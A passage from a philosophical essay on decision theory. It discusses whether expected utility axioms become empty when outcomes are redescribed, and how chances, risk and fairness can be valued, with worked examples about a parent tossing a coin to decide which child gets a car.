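The same trick works for every ranking of lotteries that numbers can represent. If V(p) is the number that ranks lottery p, we can set u(x, p) = V(p) in the general formula for every outcome x, and the expected utility of p is then V(p). This works for any V, so a ranking can violate independence, continuity or stochastic dominance and still count as maximising expected utility. For example, someone who prefers a 10% chance of £100 to a 20% chance of it counts as an expected utility maximiser. The ranking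 must still be complete and transitive, because any ranking by numbers is both.

If the probabilities aren't given, a person's beliefs are as unconstrained as her utilities. Richard Pettigrew explains why in *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014), a commentary on Lara Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*. If we attach utilities to pairs of an outcome and an act, such as "£50 from the safe option", we can pick any probabilities, and any numbers that rank the acts in her order of preference. We then choose utilities for each act's outcomes so that their probability-weighted average equals that act's number. No outcome belongs to two acts, so the utilities we choose for one act don't limit our choices for another. A man who always takes an umbrella might be nearly sure of rain and hate getting wet, or nearly sure of sunshine and enjoy carrying umbrellas in the sun.

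Buchak calls this "belief and desire proliferation". It rules out the kind of inference we made about the banana, because we can't infer anything about the utilities in a third act from a person's choice between two others. Pettigrew doesn't think this is a decisive objection, but it removes most of the theory's value for predicting what people will do.

### Even cycles fit

Transitivity goes too if the description may mention the alternative that the person turned down. Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker show this for the pleasure or pain of gambling in *The Utility of Gambling Reconsidered*. Suppose someone chooses a sure sum x over a gamble P whenever

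W(x) ≥ W(P) − C(x, P),

where W is the ordinary value of each option and C is the cost of gambling. If C can depend on both options, we can always choose it to give the answer we want. For example, take a person who prefers a sure £30 to an even chance of £100 or nothing, but prefers that gamble to a sure £40. She also prefers £40 to £30, so her preferences form a cycle. If W is the average payoff, we only have to say that gambling costs her £21 when the alternative is £30 and £9 when it is £40. The gamble is then worth £29 in the one comparison and £41 in the other.

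John Broome raised the same problem for choices without risk. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, retells Broome's example of Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because cities bore him, and prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home when he could have gone to the mountains would be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle, yet Maurice seems reasonable. We can remove the cycle by splitting "home" into staying at home as a coward, which he likes least, and staying at home without cowardice, which he likes best.

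Filipović adds an investor called Herb, who only wants a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. His only reason is that he hates the idea of buying Fiat when Volkswagen is on offer, and he feels similarly about the other pairs. If we split "Fiat" into "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" and "Fiat when the alternative is Renault", his cycle disappears just as Maurice's did. The same split works for any cycle, so if it were always allowed, transitivity would rule out no pattern of preferences.

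Broome thinks this undermines a popular view of rationality. His *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) defines a Humean as someone who believes that no preference is irrational on its own, even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger. Moderate Humeans add that some combinations of preferences are irrational, and they usually use decision theory to identify them. But if redescription makes every combination consistent, decision theory rules none out, so moderate Humeans must either accept that any pattern of preferences is rational or limit redescription.

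### Only differences that justify a preference

In *Weighing goods*, Broome (1991) proposed limiting redescription by counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. He calls such a difference a justifier. Equivalently, we can split outcomes as finely as we like, but rationality requires a person to be indifferent between two outcomes if no justifier separates them. Broome calls this a rational requirement of indifference.

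Suppose the requirement applies to Herb's two versions of "Fiat". He prefers Fiat (against Renault) to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat (against Volkswagen). If he must be indifferent between the two versions of Fiat, his preferences are cyclic again and violate transitivity. Maurice avoids this problem if cowardice really makes a day at home worse.

For Broome, a justifier is something that affects how good the outcome is. The parent's preference passes this test if it is worse for a child to lose the car without a fair chance than to lose it after one, and Broome recommended including fairness in the descriptions of outcomes. Disappointment seems to count as a justifier because it is unpleasant, and a gambler's excitement because it is enjoyable. The prime-number parent's preference fails because whether a percentage is prime makes no difference to how good it is for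 either child to have the car. She must therefore be indifferent between a car won at 53% and a car won at 50%, and we can then use the four-step argument from independence against her. Ann, the climber who wants real danger, is a harder case. Her preference passes if facing danger makes a climb more worthwhile, but many people would deny that it does.

Broome's rule is hard to apply to feelings. Filipović changes Maurice's story so that, after refusing to climb a mountain, he would spend his evening at home watching a documentary about mountains and feel silly. Filipović asks why Herb's hatred of buying Fiat isn't a justifier if feeling silly is. One possible answer is that a feeling counts when it is part of the outcome. Maurice's evening would be worse because he would feel silly throughout it, whereas Herb hates the idea of buying Fiat when he chooses and may have forgotten it by the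 time the dividends arrive. By this standard, disappointment and excitement still count. But if Herb would go on hating his shares for years, what Broome's rule implies depends on whether his hatred is reasonable or whether any lasting misery is bad enough to count.

A more basic objection is that the rule brings ethics into a theory that many people value for taking no side about ends. It also means that we can't use independence to decide whether the parent's preference is reasonable. Harsanyi thought that artificial lotteries were superfluous, so he would say that a fair toss gives the parent no justifier, while Diamond would say that it does. Both can accept independence under Broome's rule, and we have to settle their disagreement before we can tell whether the parent violates the axiom.

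This troubles Broome less than it would trouble an economist, because the subject of *Weighing goods* is the structure of good. In the preface, Broome says that economists may find his focus on good rather than preferences hard to understand, and denies that it is paternalistic. His rule is also less demanding than a complete ethical theory, because it covers which differences could justify a preference but not how much weight the parent should give to fairness. Still, anyone who wants a theory that works for good and bad people alike has to look for another limit on redescription.

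### What the person cares about

An alternative is to let each person's own concerns decide whether two outcomes are the same. Philip Pettit defended a version of this in 1991. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, explains that for Pettit, people want options because of their properties. For example, John wants to go to the cinema because he would enjoy the film, but also wants to stay at home because going would disappoint his mother. To know whether two outcomes are the same for John, we have to know which properties move him. Pettit thinks we learn this from everyday psychology and can't learn it from decision theory.

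James Dreier's *Rational preference* (1996) is more sympathetic to Humeans and offers a test. As Mamou reports it, we ask Maurice whether he cares that staying at home would mean refusing the mountains. If he hadn't noticed the cycle in his preferences, or had noticed it and didn't care, he is irrational. If he says he cares, we can check by asking how he ranks mountaineering against a day at home when Rome was the alternative. He can never face that choice, because once mountaineering is an option, staying at home means refusing it. But if he would prefer that day at home, his concern about cowardice is real and his preferences are consistent.

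Mamou thinks reasonable people can fail the test. He imagines Mauricette, who has the same cycle as Maurice for different reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to staying at home. She loves Rome more than the mountains, but she feels homesick there if she could have stayed at home. In her case, we need to split Rome. If we ask her about home and the mountains instead, she will say she prefers the mountains even when Rome was the alternative to home, so she fails. Dreier could apply the test to every outcome, and Mauricette would then pass. Mamou objects that this would require people to settle many impossible comparisons before they count as rational.

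Under a rule of this kind, the parent passes if she would be more pleased to hear that her son had won the car in a fair toss than that somebody had picked him. Ann passes because a safe climb is worth little to her, without anyone having to decide whether danger is good. Thrill and disappointment pass for anyone who cares about them. But the prime-number parent also passes if she sincerely likes primes, and so does Herb, who really hates buying a Fiat when a Volkswagen is available.

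The rule does exclude people who made a mistake, such as someone who chose the 53-to-47 coin because she misread the odds. It can also exclude people who invent a concern to excuse their choices, because a real concern tends to affect other choices too. If the prime-number parent doesn't care about primes when she divides the chances of a holiday between the children, we have some reason to doubt her explanation. However, she can reply that she only cares about primes when cars are at stake, and the rule gives us no grounds to call that unreasonable. A Humean could accept this result, because on the Humean view criticising odd tastes isn't part of a theory of rationality.

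Mamou thinks the problem arises before decision theory applies. The theory assumes that someone has already described the choice in a way that includes everything relevant to the person. The axioms apply to that description but don't determine whether it is right, so he thinks we need a separate theory of how people represent their choices. His defence answers the charge that the axioms are empty once the outcomes are fixed. It is less help to an observer who sees only the choices and has to guess the outcomes.

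Filipović would give up fine descriptions and accept that the axioms apply only in some domains. Transitivity would apply to an investor whose only aim is a high return, so Herb would be irrational however he felt, but it need not apply to Maurice. If we extend the idea to independence, the parent would have to satisfy that axiom when she insures the car but not when she gives it away. We would then have to decide where each domain ends, which requires the same judgements about what is relevant.

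### Does the risk belong to any outcome?

Buchak thinks some attitudes to risk do not belong in the outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares two people who both prefer one cup of coffee to a coin toss for two cups or none. One of them can't tolerate a second cup. The other enjoys each of the first several cups equally, but she would need a very good prize to give up a guaranteed minimum. Her attitude, which Buchak calls global sensitivity, is about how the possible results are spread across the whole gamble. Expected utility theory has to represent her as valuing extra cups less, which she would say is false.

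Someone could add a feature to the outcomes, such as "no coffee, when I could have had a cup for certain". But if the toss leaves her with nothing, she might say that this is no worse than having no coffee because the café was shut. By contrast, Bob, in an example from Stefánsson and Bradley, doesn't want his father's spare watch, but he is outraged when his father decides to give it to his sibling, and satisfied when his father tosses a coin instead. For Bob, not getting the watch after a fair chance is much better than not getting it without one. The chance remains part of what happened to him, so a description of his outcome ought to include it.

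Pettigrew replies that even the coffee drinker's attitude can be included in the outcomes without making the theory empty. He uses Buchak's own rule to limit the utilities. For a gamble with two possible results, her rule takes the utility of the worse result and adds the difference between the two utilities, multiplied by a weight. A cautious person's weight is lower than the probability of the better result. If the weight is the square of that probability, an even chance gets a weight of ¼, and the toss for two cups or none is worth half a cup.

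Pettigrew turns this into an ordinary average by changing the utilities. At even odds, we multiply the utility of the better result by ¼ ÷ ½ = ½ and the utility of the worse result by ¾ ÷ ½ = 1½. For a toss between five cups and two, Buchak's rule gives 2 + ¼ × 3 = 2.75. On Pettigrew's, five cups from this toss have a utility of 2.5 and two cups a utility of 3, so the average is again 2.75. Because the multipliers come from a single attitude to risk, we can't choose them separately for each lottery.

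Pettigrew's restriction rules out the ordinary parent as well as the prime-number parent. Multiplying the utilities in this way never makes a gamble between two equally good things better than either of them, so tossing a coin between her children is worth the same as picking one. It also rules out Ann, because no risk of death can improve a climb under this rule. Of the cases considered here, the restriction fits only people who are cautious or bold about the spread of results, including many who make the Allais choices.

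It also produces strange utilities. In the toss above, two cups are worth 3 and five cups are worth 2.5, as if she hoped to get less coffee. Pettigrew explains this by saying that a cautious person values the worst result more highly when it comes from a gamble, because she was sure of at least that much and also had a chance of more. But the oddity depends on where we put zero on the utility scale. If we put zero at two cups instead of none, two cups from the toss are worth 0 and five are worth 1.5, although her ranking of gambles hasn't changed. The choice of zero is arbitrary, so these numbers can't measure how she feels about each result.

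Buchak also objects that decision theory is about choosing means to ends. Acts are the means and outcomes are the ends, and utility should attach first to the ends. An outcome described as "£50 from the safe option" mixes the two. Pettigrew replies, following the philosopher Bernard Williams, that it is neither irrational nor immoral to think a person's death worse if you cause it yourself. A soldier who refuses to shoot a prisoner, though he knows another soldier will, cares about the act as well as the death. Even Broome's statement of the moderate Humean's rule about means and ends applies only to people with "no intrinsic preference" between the means. Buchak could say that moral cases are special, but Pettigrew sees no reason why they should be.

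The reluctant soldier is a good model for the parent, who also cares about how a result came about, but not for the coffee drinker if all she wants is coffee.

Weirich would describe more people as caring about risk. He had already argued in *Risk's place in decision rules* (2001) that expected utility theory can handle risk if we understand outcomes broadly enough. In *Risk as a Consequence* (2016 preprint, published in a journal in 2020), he counts any event the agent cares about as a relevant consequence of an option. On this view, someone who dislikes running a risk suffers something bad however the coin lands. If running the risk is as bad for the coffee drinker as losing half a cup, the toss leaves her with the equivalent of 1.5 or minus 0.5 cups, which averages half a cup. Buchak's rule gave the same answer, so the choice between one cup and the toss can't show which description is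 true.

If the penalty for risk may vary freely from one gamble to another, it can fit almost any transitive ranking, as Diecidue, Schmidt and Wakker point out. Weirich's answer depends on where utilities come from. If we evaluate options using only a person's preferences, he thinks a narrow account of consequences may be appropriate. If we can also define her utilities independently of her preferences, for example as the strength of her desires, we can use a broad account that includes risk. The proof of emptiness shows that for any ranking, some function of the form u(x, p) fits it, but not that this function measures how much she wants anything.

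Many economists define utility by preference and would reject this answer. The answer also requires evidence about desires that does not come from choices, and people's reports of their own motives are often unreliable. But without such evidence we can't tell whether a coffee drinker who refuses the toss dislikes risk, gives extra weight to the worst case, or can't drink a second cup. If the prime-number parent tells us truthfully that she loves primes, then under Weirich's approach we have to accept her utilities as real. To call her unreasonable, we would still need something like Broome's requirements of indifference.

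## Can chances themselves be given a value?

When the parent's sister phones to say that the son has won a fair toss, the parent has nothing left to choose, but she can still be more or less pleased by the news. In the 1960s the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker built a decision theory on attitudes of this kind. Their theory assigns utility to propositions, which are statements that may be true or false. The utility of a proposition, which Jeffrey called its desirability, measures how much a person would welcome the news that it is true. Acts, outcomes and events are all propositions, so the person can rank them on one scale.

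One rule connects the values. Suppose A can come true in several ways, A₁ to Aₙ, that exclude one another. Then

V(A) = Σ V(Aᵢ)P(Aᵢ | A),

where P(Aᵢ | A) is how likely the person thinks Aᵢ is if A is true. Suppose the parent values her son's having the car at 10.1 if he won it in a fair toss and at 10 if somebody picked him. If she hears only that he has the car, and thinks it 70% likely that there was a toss, the news is worth 0.7 × 10.1 + 0.3 × 10 = 10.07 to her. "The son has the car" has no fixed value in this theory, because its value depends on how she thinks it came about.

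### Why the impossible lotteries disappear

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's both required the parent to rank impossible options. Bolker and Jeffrey's theory requires her to rank only the propositions she can form with "and", "or" and "not". If she joins "the son wins a fair toss" to "the daughter wins a fair toss" with "or", she gets "one of them wins a fair toss", which is possible. The theory weights each of the two by how likely she thinks it is, so she never has to consider a 90% chance that the son wins a fair toss. If she joins them with "and", she gets a contradiction, and the theory gives contradictions no desirability.

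The axiom closest to independence here is much weaker. It requires that if A and B can't both be true, "A or B" is no better than the better of the two and no worse than the worse. The parent's preferences satisfy it. A fair toss has two possible outcomes, each worth 10.1, so the toss is worth 10.1. Its value doesn't have to lie between the values of picking the son outright and picking the daughter outright, because neither is a possible outcome of a fair toss.

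The theory also distinguishes between utilities that lead to the same choices. Values of 10.1 and 10.1 for the two results of a fair toss lead to the same choices as values of 10.4 and 9.8, but she would welcome news of either result equally only with the first pair. She can tell us whether she does, but an economist who infers preferences only from choices can't use her answer.

### What the theory gives up

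In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, a person's preferences determine her utilities once we pick a unit and a zero. In Bolker and Jeffrey's theory, they usually don't, and they may not determine her probabilities either. The table shows two sets of numbers for someone thinking about tomorrow's weather.

| News | Probability (first set) | Desirability (first set) | Probability (second set) | Desirability (second set) |
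|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Sun or cloud | 2/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 2/5 |
| Cloud | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Sun or rain | 2/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Cloud or rain | 2/3 | −1/2 | 1/2 | −2/3 |
| Rain | 1/3 | −1 | 1/6 | −2 |

Both sets obey the averaging rule and rank the six pieces of news in the same order, so we can't tell from her preferences whether she thinks rain is as likely as sun and mildly dislikes it, or thinks rain is unlikely and dreads it. We also can't compare differences in desirability as we could with the fruit. The step from rain to cloud is as large as the step from cloud to sun in the first set, but three times as large in the second. To get the second set, we multiply each probability by 1 + V/2 and divide each desirability by the same number. Some rescaling of this kind is always possible unless her desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit.

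Known chances can remove this slack. Suppose she will win £100 if a coin she knows to be fair lands heads. The rescaling raises the probability of whatever she likes, so in the second set she would be more than 50% confident of winning. If we require people to match their beliefs to known chances, only one set of probabilities remains, and her desirabilities are again fixed except for the choice of unit and zero. But this adds a rule about belief that doesn't come from her preferences.

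### Worlds paired with chances

Stefánsson and Bradley extended the theory to propositions about chances. In their version, each possibility pairs a world, which settles all the ordinary facts, with a chance function, which gives each ordinary proposition an objective probability. For example, a pair might combine a world in which the son gets the car with an even chance for each child. A lottery is then a proposition, such as "the son's chance is ½ and the daughter's chance is ½". The chance functions cover only ordinary facts, so the theory cannot represent a 90% chance of "the son wins a fair toss".

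Stefánsson and Bradley use this framework to ask whether a chance can still matter once we know what happened. Suppose you drive home and then find that one of your wheels was so loose that only luck kept it on. Was the risk bad for you, even though there was no accident? The usual answer in economics and risk analysis is no. They relate this answer to two other principles. Let L be a proposition that gives each of the outcomes A₁ to Aₙ its chance, p₁ to pₙ.

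- Chance Neutrality: V(L and Aᵢ) = V(Aᵢ). Once you know that an outcome has happened, it makes no difference to you what its chance was.
- The Principal Principle: P(Aᵢ | L) = pᵢ. If you know the chance of something, you should believe in it to exactly that degree. The philosopher David Lewis gave the principle its name in 1980.
- Linearity, as in expected utility theory: V(L) = Σ pᵢV(Aᵢ).

The first two principles imply the third, and the proof takes three lines:

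1. By the averaging rule, V(L) = Σ V(L and Aᵢ)P(Aᵢ | L).
2. By Chance Neutrality, we can replace V(L and Aᵢ) with V(Aᵢ), so V(L) = Σ V(Aᵢ)P(Aᵢ | L).
3. By the Principal Principle, we can replace P(Aᵢ | L) with pᵢ, so V(L) = Σ pᵢV(Aᵢ).

The parent accepts the first line, which assigns the fair toss a value of 10.1. She rejects the second, because she prefers her son getting the car after an even chance to his getting it by whatever means. She accepts the third because, like everyone else, she believes in heads to degree one half.

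Both principles need small corrections. If a reliable oracle has told you that the coin will land heads, you should believe the oracle and ignore the chance, so the Principal Principle applies only to people without such information. Chance Neutrality must also account for chances that are evidence about something else. A patient may be sorry to learn that her disease is rare, but only because doctors are then less likely to have found a treatment. Stefánsson and Bradley therefore restate Chance Neutrality for complete worlds, in which every ordinary fact is settled, and prove a matching version of the theorem.

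### Is Linearity a requirement of rationality?

Stefánsson and Bradley use the theorem to argue that Chance Neutrality isn't rationally required. They say that the Principal Principle is required but Linearity isn't. If Chance Neutrality were required along with the Principal Principle, Linearity would have to be too.

They defend the Principal Principle with the case of Alice, who wants $100 and cares about nothing else. She knows that one lottery gives her a 30% chance of winning it and another a 20% chance, but her degree of belief that she will win is higher for the second, so she picks that one. Someone who cares only about the money and knowingly takes the smaller chance of it surely makes a mistake.

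Stefánsson and Bradley's case against Linearity rests on Rabin's theorem. The most convincing version covers only a limited range of wealth, because rich people might well accept small bets. Suppose someone refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $125 whenever she has less than $300,000. If Linearity holds and each extra dollar is worth less to her than the one before, then when she has $290,000 she must also refuse an even chance of losing $600 or winning $36 billion. Stefánsson and Bradley see nothing irrational in refusing only the first bet. Without Chance Neutrality, they can explain that refusal by her attitude to the chances.

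If this argument refutes averaging by chances, it seems to refute averaging by degrees of belief as well, yet Stefánsson and Bradley reject Linearity only for chances and still average by degrees of belief. Suppose the bet is on a coin that has either two heads or two tails, and she has no idea which. The chance of heads is already 1 or 0, so a special attitude to middling chances can't explain why she refuses to bet on it. If she refuses the small bet on this coin too, Rabin's calculation applies to her degrees of belief and leads again to the absurd result that she must refuse to risk $600 on the coin for $36 billion.

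*What is Risk Aversion?* (2016), a later defence of the same theory, gives a simpler argument. If rationality is a matter of consistency, it can restrict how a person's values fit together but not what she values. Chance Neutrality forbids her to value a particular kind of thing, so it can't be a requirement of consistency. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's attitude to small bets. A follower of Broome will reply that rationality does require some indifferences, but must then show that an even chance, or a real danger, never makes an outcome better.

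### Does this save independence?

Stefánsson and Bradley stress that they are arguing against Chance Neutrality, not the independence axiom, which its supporters regard as a condition of consistent choice over time. They are right that a person can violate Chance Neutrality and still satisfy independence. Suppose someone values a certain £100 at 1, and a chance p of it at the square root of p. An even chance is worth about 0.71 to her, which violates Linearity. But she always prefers a larger chance of £100 to a smaller one, which is all that independence requires when the only prizes are £100 and nothing.

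The parent can't avoid the four-step argument this way, because it used only her ranking of lotteries over two outcomes, "the son has the car" and "the daughter has the car", and that ranking hasn't changed. Ann's ranking of climbs also violates the axiom. The theory gives them a value function that fits their preferences without any impossible lotteries, and it explains why they reject independence for ordinary outcomes.

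### The climber, the parent and the watch

For Ann, the summit's value depends on the danger. Suppose a safe summit is worth 10 to her, a summit reached with a risk of death of at least 1% is worth 100, and death is worth −1,000. A climb with a 1% risk is then worth 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89. At a 5% risk the value falls to 45, and at 10% it is −10, so she stays at home. These numbers are crude, since her courage presumably doesn't begin at exactly 1%, but they reproduce her refusal of both the harmless climb and the foolish one.

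The parent's preference follows if chances, like money, have diminishing marginal value, with each increase worth less than the one before. Bradley (2014) proposes this in *Ellsberg’s Paradox and the Value of Chances* and uses it to explain why lotteries seem the best way to distribute something indivisible. If raising a child's chance from zero to one half is worth more than raising it from one half to one, then giving two children a half-chance each is worth more than giving one child a certainty.

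The formula we used for the parent, 10 + 0.4p(1 − p), turns out to be a case of this. Suppose that a chance p of the car for either child is worth 10.2p − 0.2p². The lottery's value is then the sum of the values of the two chances:

| Son's chance | Value of his chance | Value of his sister's chance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| ¾ | 7.5375 | 2.5375 | 10.075 |
| ½ | 5.05 | 5.05 | 10.1 |

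A 50% chance of getting the car is worth only 1% more than half the car's value, but that is enough to make tossing a coin the best option. The original formula added a separate bonus for equality. Here the bonus comes from valuing each child's chance separately, so the parent doesn't need to care about equality as such.

Bob, who was satisfied once his father tossed a coin for the spare watch, fits this pattern less well. He doesn't want the watch, so a chance of it can't be valuable to him as a portion of something good. We can still represent him by assigning having no watch a value of −10 if he never had a chance of it and 0 if he lost a fair toss. He violates Chance Neutrality, because the chance matters to him even when he knows he hasn't got the watch. But diminishing marginal value doesn't explain those numbers, so we have to look for the explanation in what his father did.

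### Two coins and Ellsberg's paradox

Bradley (2016), in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the value of chances*, applies the same idea to a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. *What is Risk Aversion?* contains a simple version with two coins. You know that one is fair. The other has either two heads or two tails, but you don't know which. You can win $10 by betting on heads. Most people are equally confident of heads with either coin. But in experiments on similar choices, people tend to prefer known chances, so they would pay more to bet on the fair coin. Economists call this ambiguity aversion, and it looks irrational if only the prize and your confidence of winning it matter.

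If chances have diminishing marginal value, the preference makes sense. Suppose an even chance of the $10 is worth 0.6 times as much as the $10 itself. A bet on the fair coin gives you that even chance for certain, so it is worth 0.6. A bet on the other coin gives you either the prize for certain or no chance of it. You think these are equally likely, so the bet is worth 0.5.

### Equal chances or equal treatment?

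The parent could also use the second coin to decide who gets the car. One child would already be certain to win and the other would have no chance, so by her formula the procedure is worth 10, no more than picking a child. But if neither she nor the children know which kind of coin it is, and nobody chose it to favour either child, many people would think this about as fair as an ordinary toss. They would probably say the same about a fair coin that has already landed under a cup, although on most theories of chance the chance of heads is by then either 1 or 0.

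A defender of chances can answer that the covered coin did have an even chance of landing heads a minute earlier. Stefánsson and Bradley note that chances change over time, so strictly speaking, a proposition about a chance must include a date. The parent could therefore value the children's chances as they stood before the toss. But their theory doesn't specify which date she should use, so the earlier question of when a lottery starts remains open.

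An equal chance also isn't enough for fairness. Suppose Bob's father posts the watch to Bob's sibling, but a faulty sorting machine has an even chance of sending it to Bob instead. Bob has the same chance as in the coin toss, but he is unlikely to be satisfied, because his father still meant to leave him out. Stefánsson and Bradley write that for Bob, "being given this chance is part of being treated equally to his sibling". The words "being given" seem important. If so, Bob cares about how his father treats him, and in this family tossing a coin is a way of treating the children as equals.

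The theory can represent this, since it can give each combination of treatment and chance its own value. But it weakens the claim that Bob violates Chance Neutrality in the version for complete worlds. A complete world includes the fact that his father tossed a symmetrical coin. Once Bob knows that, it is unclear why he should also care about the chance itself. The same is true of Ann, if a complete world includes the loose rock and the approaching storm. Some philosophers think that ordinary facts like these determine all the chances. On their view, each complete world already settles what the chances were, so nobody could violate this version of Chance Neutrality. Linearity for complete worlds would then follow, but it would have little content, because each world could occur in only one lottery.

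Stefánsson's article *Fair Chance and Modal Consequentialism* (2015) looks for the value in what could have happened. Modal consequentialism is the view that the value of an actual outcome can depend on what would have been the case if things had gone differently. If the son has the car, it may matter that his sister would have had it if the coin had landed tails. This captures the difference between losing a toss and never being considered. It also explains what Bob is complaining about, since he could point to nothing in his father's original plan that would have brought him the watch. However, the sister would also have had the car on tails if the coin were one that lands heads 99 times in 100. To explain why a fair coin is better than that one, we still have to refer to the chance of tails.

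### Dominance again

In *Chance as a Guide to Life*, Bradley (2025) has since defended a principle that Ann seems to violate. He argues that when every option leads to either a good result or a bad one, we should always choose the option with the higher known chance of the good result. His reason is that, other things being equal, a higher chance of something desirable is better than a lower one, and he shows that stochastic dominance follows, given a few standard assumptions. If reaching the summit is the good result and death is the bad one, then by this principle Ann should take the safest climb.

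His definition of results removes the conflict. He groups possible states of the world by their total value to the person, and he allows an act's being fair, honourable or risky to contribute to that value. So reaching the summit by the safe climb and reaching it by the dangerous one are different results for Ann. With the numbers above, the safe climb is certain to give her 10, while the dangerous one has a 99% chance of giving her 100 and a 1% chance of giving her −1,000. Neither climb dominates the other, because the dangerous one has the higher chance of a result worth at least 100 and the safe one has the higher chance of a result worth at least 10.

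The parent does even better. If she slightly prefers her son to have the car, we add 0.1 to both outcomes in which he gets it. Picking him is then worth 10.1, while a fair toss is worth 10.2 if he wins and 10.1 if his sister does. The toss dominates picking him because it can't turn out worse and may turn out better.

Dominance in this sense rules out fewer odd preferences than it did when the outcomes were sums of money. Because Alice cared only about the money, she was irrational to prefer a 20% chance of $100 to a 30% chance. If she says she enjoys winning against the odds, winning $100 at a 20% chance and winning it at a 30% chance have different values for her, and dominance no longer settles her choice.

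### Does the theory predict anything?

Stefánsson and Bradley describe their proposal as a principled form of redescription, which avoids the charge of emptiness because it adds only chances to the outcomes. This restriction means Herb can't excuse his cycle by distinguishing two kinds of Fiat share, because whether Volkswagen is on the list isn't a chance. But the axioms put no limit on how a person values the chances themselves, so the theory doesn't rule out the prime-number parent. In *What is Risk Aversion?*, Stefánsson and Bradley accept that the curve relating chances to their value could have any shape, and treat its actual shape as a question for experiments.

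Once we have measured someone's curve, though, the theory predicts further choices. We can measure it without assuming anything about her attitude to money by using her uncertainty about something already settled. Suppose a sealed box may contain a prize. If she finds a fair coin flip for the prize exactly as good as owning a box that she is 60% sure contains it, then an even chance is worth 0.6 as much to her as the prize. We can do the same for other chances, and then work out how she should choose between any bets on the prize that combine known chances with unknown ones.

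A comparison with existing experiments shows that such predictions can go wrong. In a well-known study by Kahneman and Tversky, people's median cash equivalent for a lottery ticket depended on its chance of winning $100 as follows:

| Chance of $100 | 5% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally good sum of money | $14 | $25 | $36 | $52 | $78 |

If money had constant marginal value over this range, an even chance of $100 would be worth only 0.36 of the prize. A bet on the coin with either two heads or two tails would be worth 0.5, so someone with these attitudes should prefer it to a bet on the fair coin. In Ellsberg's paradox, people tend to do the opposite.

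*What is Risk Aversion?* resolves this by letting the value of money diminish too, but in a different pattern from the value of chances. A person who gives the answers in the table and still prefers the fair coin must value $36 more than half as much as $100, so the first $36 of the prize matters more to her than the remaining $64. That is a surprisingly steep decline for such small sums, and Rabin's theorem makes it hard to believe of anyone who thinks in terms of total wealth. It is more plausible of someone who values a gain separately from what she already owns, but her attitude to chances would then explain less of her caution.

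## What if the independence axiom is given up?

The parent could reject the independence axiom instead of adding chances to the outcomes. She would keep her three outcomes (the son has the car, the daughter has it, or nobody does), but the value of a lottery would not have to be the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes. Economists have developed many theories without independence since the Allais paradox, but the best-known ones can't represent her preferences either.

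### Why the familiar alternatives fail

Buchak's rule is a version of rank-dependent utility. It takes the utility of a lottery's worst result and adds weighted improvements to it. Suppose the utility is 10 whichever child gets the car. Then neither result of a coin toss improves on the other, so the toss is worth 10 + r × 0 = 10, whatever the weight r of an even chance.

Cumulative prospect theory, the later version of Kahneman and Tversky's theory of choice, weights gains and losses separately. But two equally good results are gains or losses of the same size, so the toss is again worth the same as picking a child. Theories of disappointment aversion give extra weight to results that are worse than the lottery as a whole, and a lottery between two equally good results can't disappoint anyone. Feldman and López Vargas point out that none of these theories can explain tossing a coin for the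 sake of fairness if they start from a ranking of what people end up with. The formula for a thrill that grows with the stakes can't explain it either, because the parent has nothing at stake when both results are equally good.

Fudenberg and Levine say that prospect theory even satisfies independence for fair coin tosses, because it does not distort a probability of one half. Common estimates of the theory's probability weights do distort it, but the argument above works for any weights.

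Rank-dependent utility can't make the toss the best option even if the parent slightly prefers that one child have the car. Suppose the son's having the car is worth 10.1 and the daughter's having it is worth 10. The toss is then worth 10 + 0.1r, where r is the weight on the better outcome. Since r is at most 1, the toss is never better than giving the car to the son. The same is true in any theory that keeps stochastic dominance over plain outcomes. A parent who prefers the toss therefore has to give up dominance over plain outcomes as well as independence, which is hard to accept if dominance is a minimal requirement of rationality.

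### A formula that works

Let s be the son's chance of getting the car and d the daughter's. The parent could rank lotteries by

V = 10(s + d) + 0.4sd.

Without the last term, this is ordinary expected utility, with a car worth 10 whoever gets it. The last term is zero if only one child has a chance of getting the car. For a given total chance, it is largest when the children's chances are equal.

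| Lottery | Son's chance | Daughter's chance | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the car to the son | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Toss a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 10.1 |
| Use a 75-25 coin | 0.75 | 0.25 | 10.075 |
| Toss fairly, with a 2% risk of no car | 0.49 | 0.49 | about 9.90 |

The four-step argument against her now fails at the second step. Giving the car to the son and giving it to the daughter are each worth 10. But mixing each option half and half with giving it to the son produces a sure gift to the son, worth 10, and a fair toss, worth 10.1.

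The last row is Critch's lottery. She would rather give the car to her son than hold the lottery, so she agrees with Critch about the 2% risk, but fairness is more than a tie-breaker for her. If there is a risk x that nobody gets the car and the children have equal chances otherwise, the lottery is worth 10(1 − x) + 0.1(1 − x)². This falls to 10 when x is about 0.98%, so she would accept a risk of up to roughly 1% to keep the toss fair. A parent who cared more about fairness would replace 0.4 with a larger number. With 2.2, that parent would accept a risk of nearly 5%.

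The formula also gives a sensible answer if she slightly prefers her son to have the car. If we replace 10s with 10.1s, the best lottery gives him a 62.5% chance. The crude redescription that ignored the odds implied that she should use a coin as biased as possible. If his having the car were worth at least 0.4 more than his sister's having it, she would give it to him.

V also satisfies another kind of dominance, in which raising one child's chance without lowering the other's always makes the lottery better. The parent can therefore reject dominance over results and still never lower one child's chance without raising the other's.

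### Quadratic welfare functions

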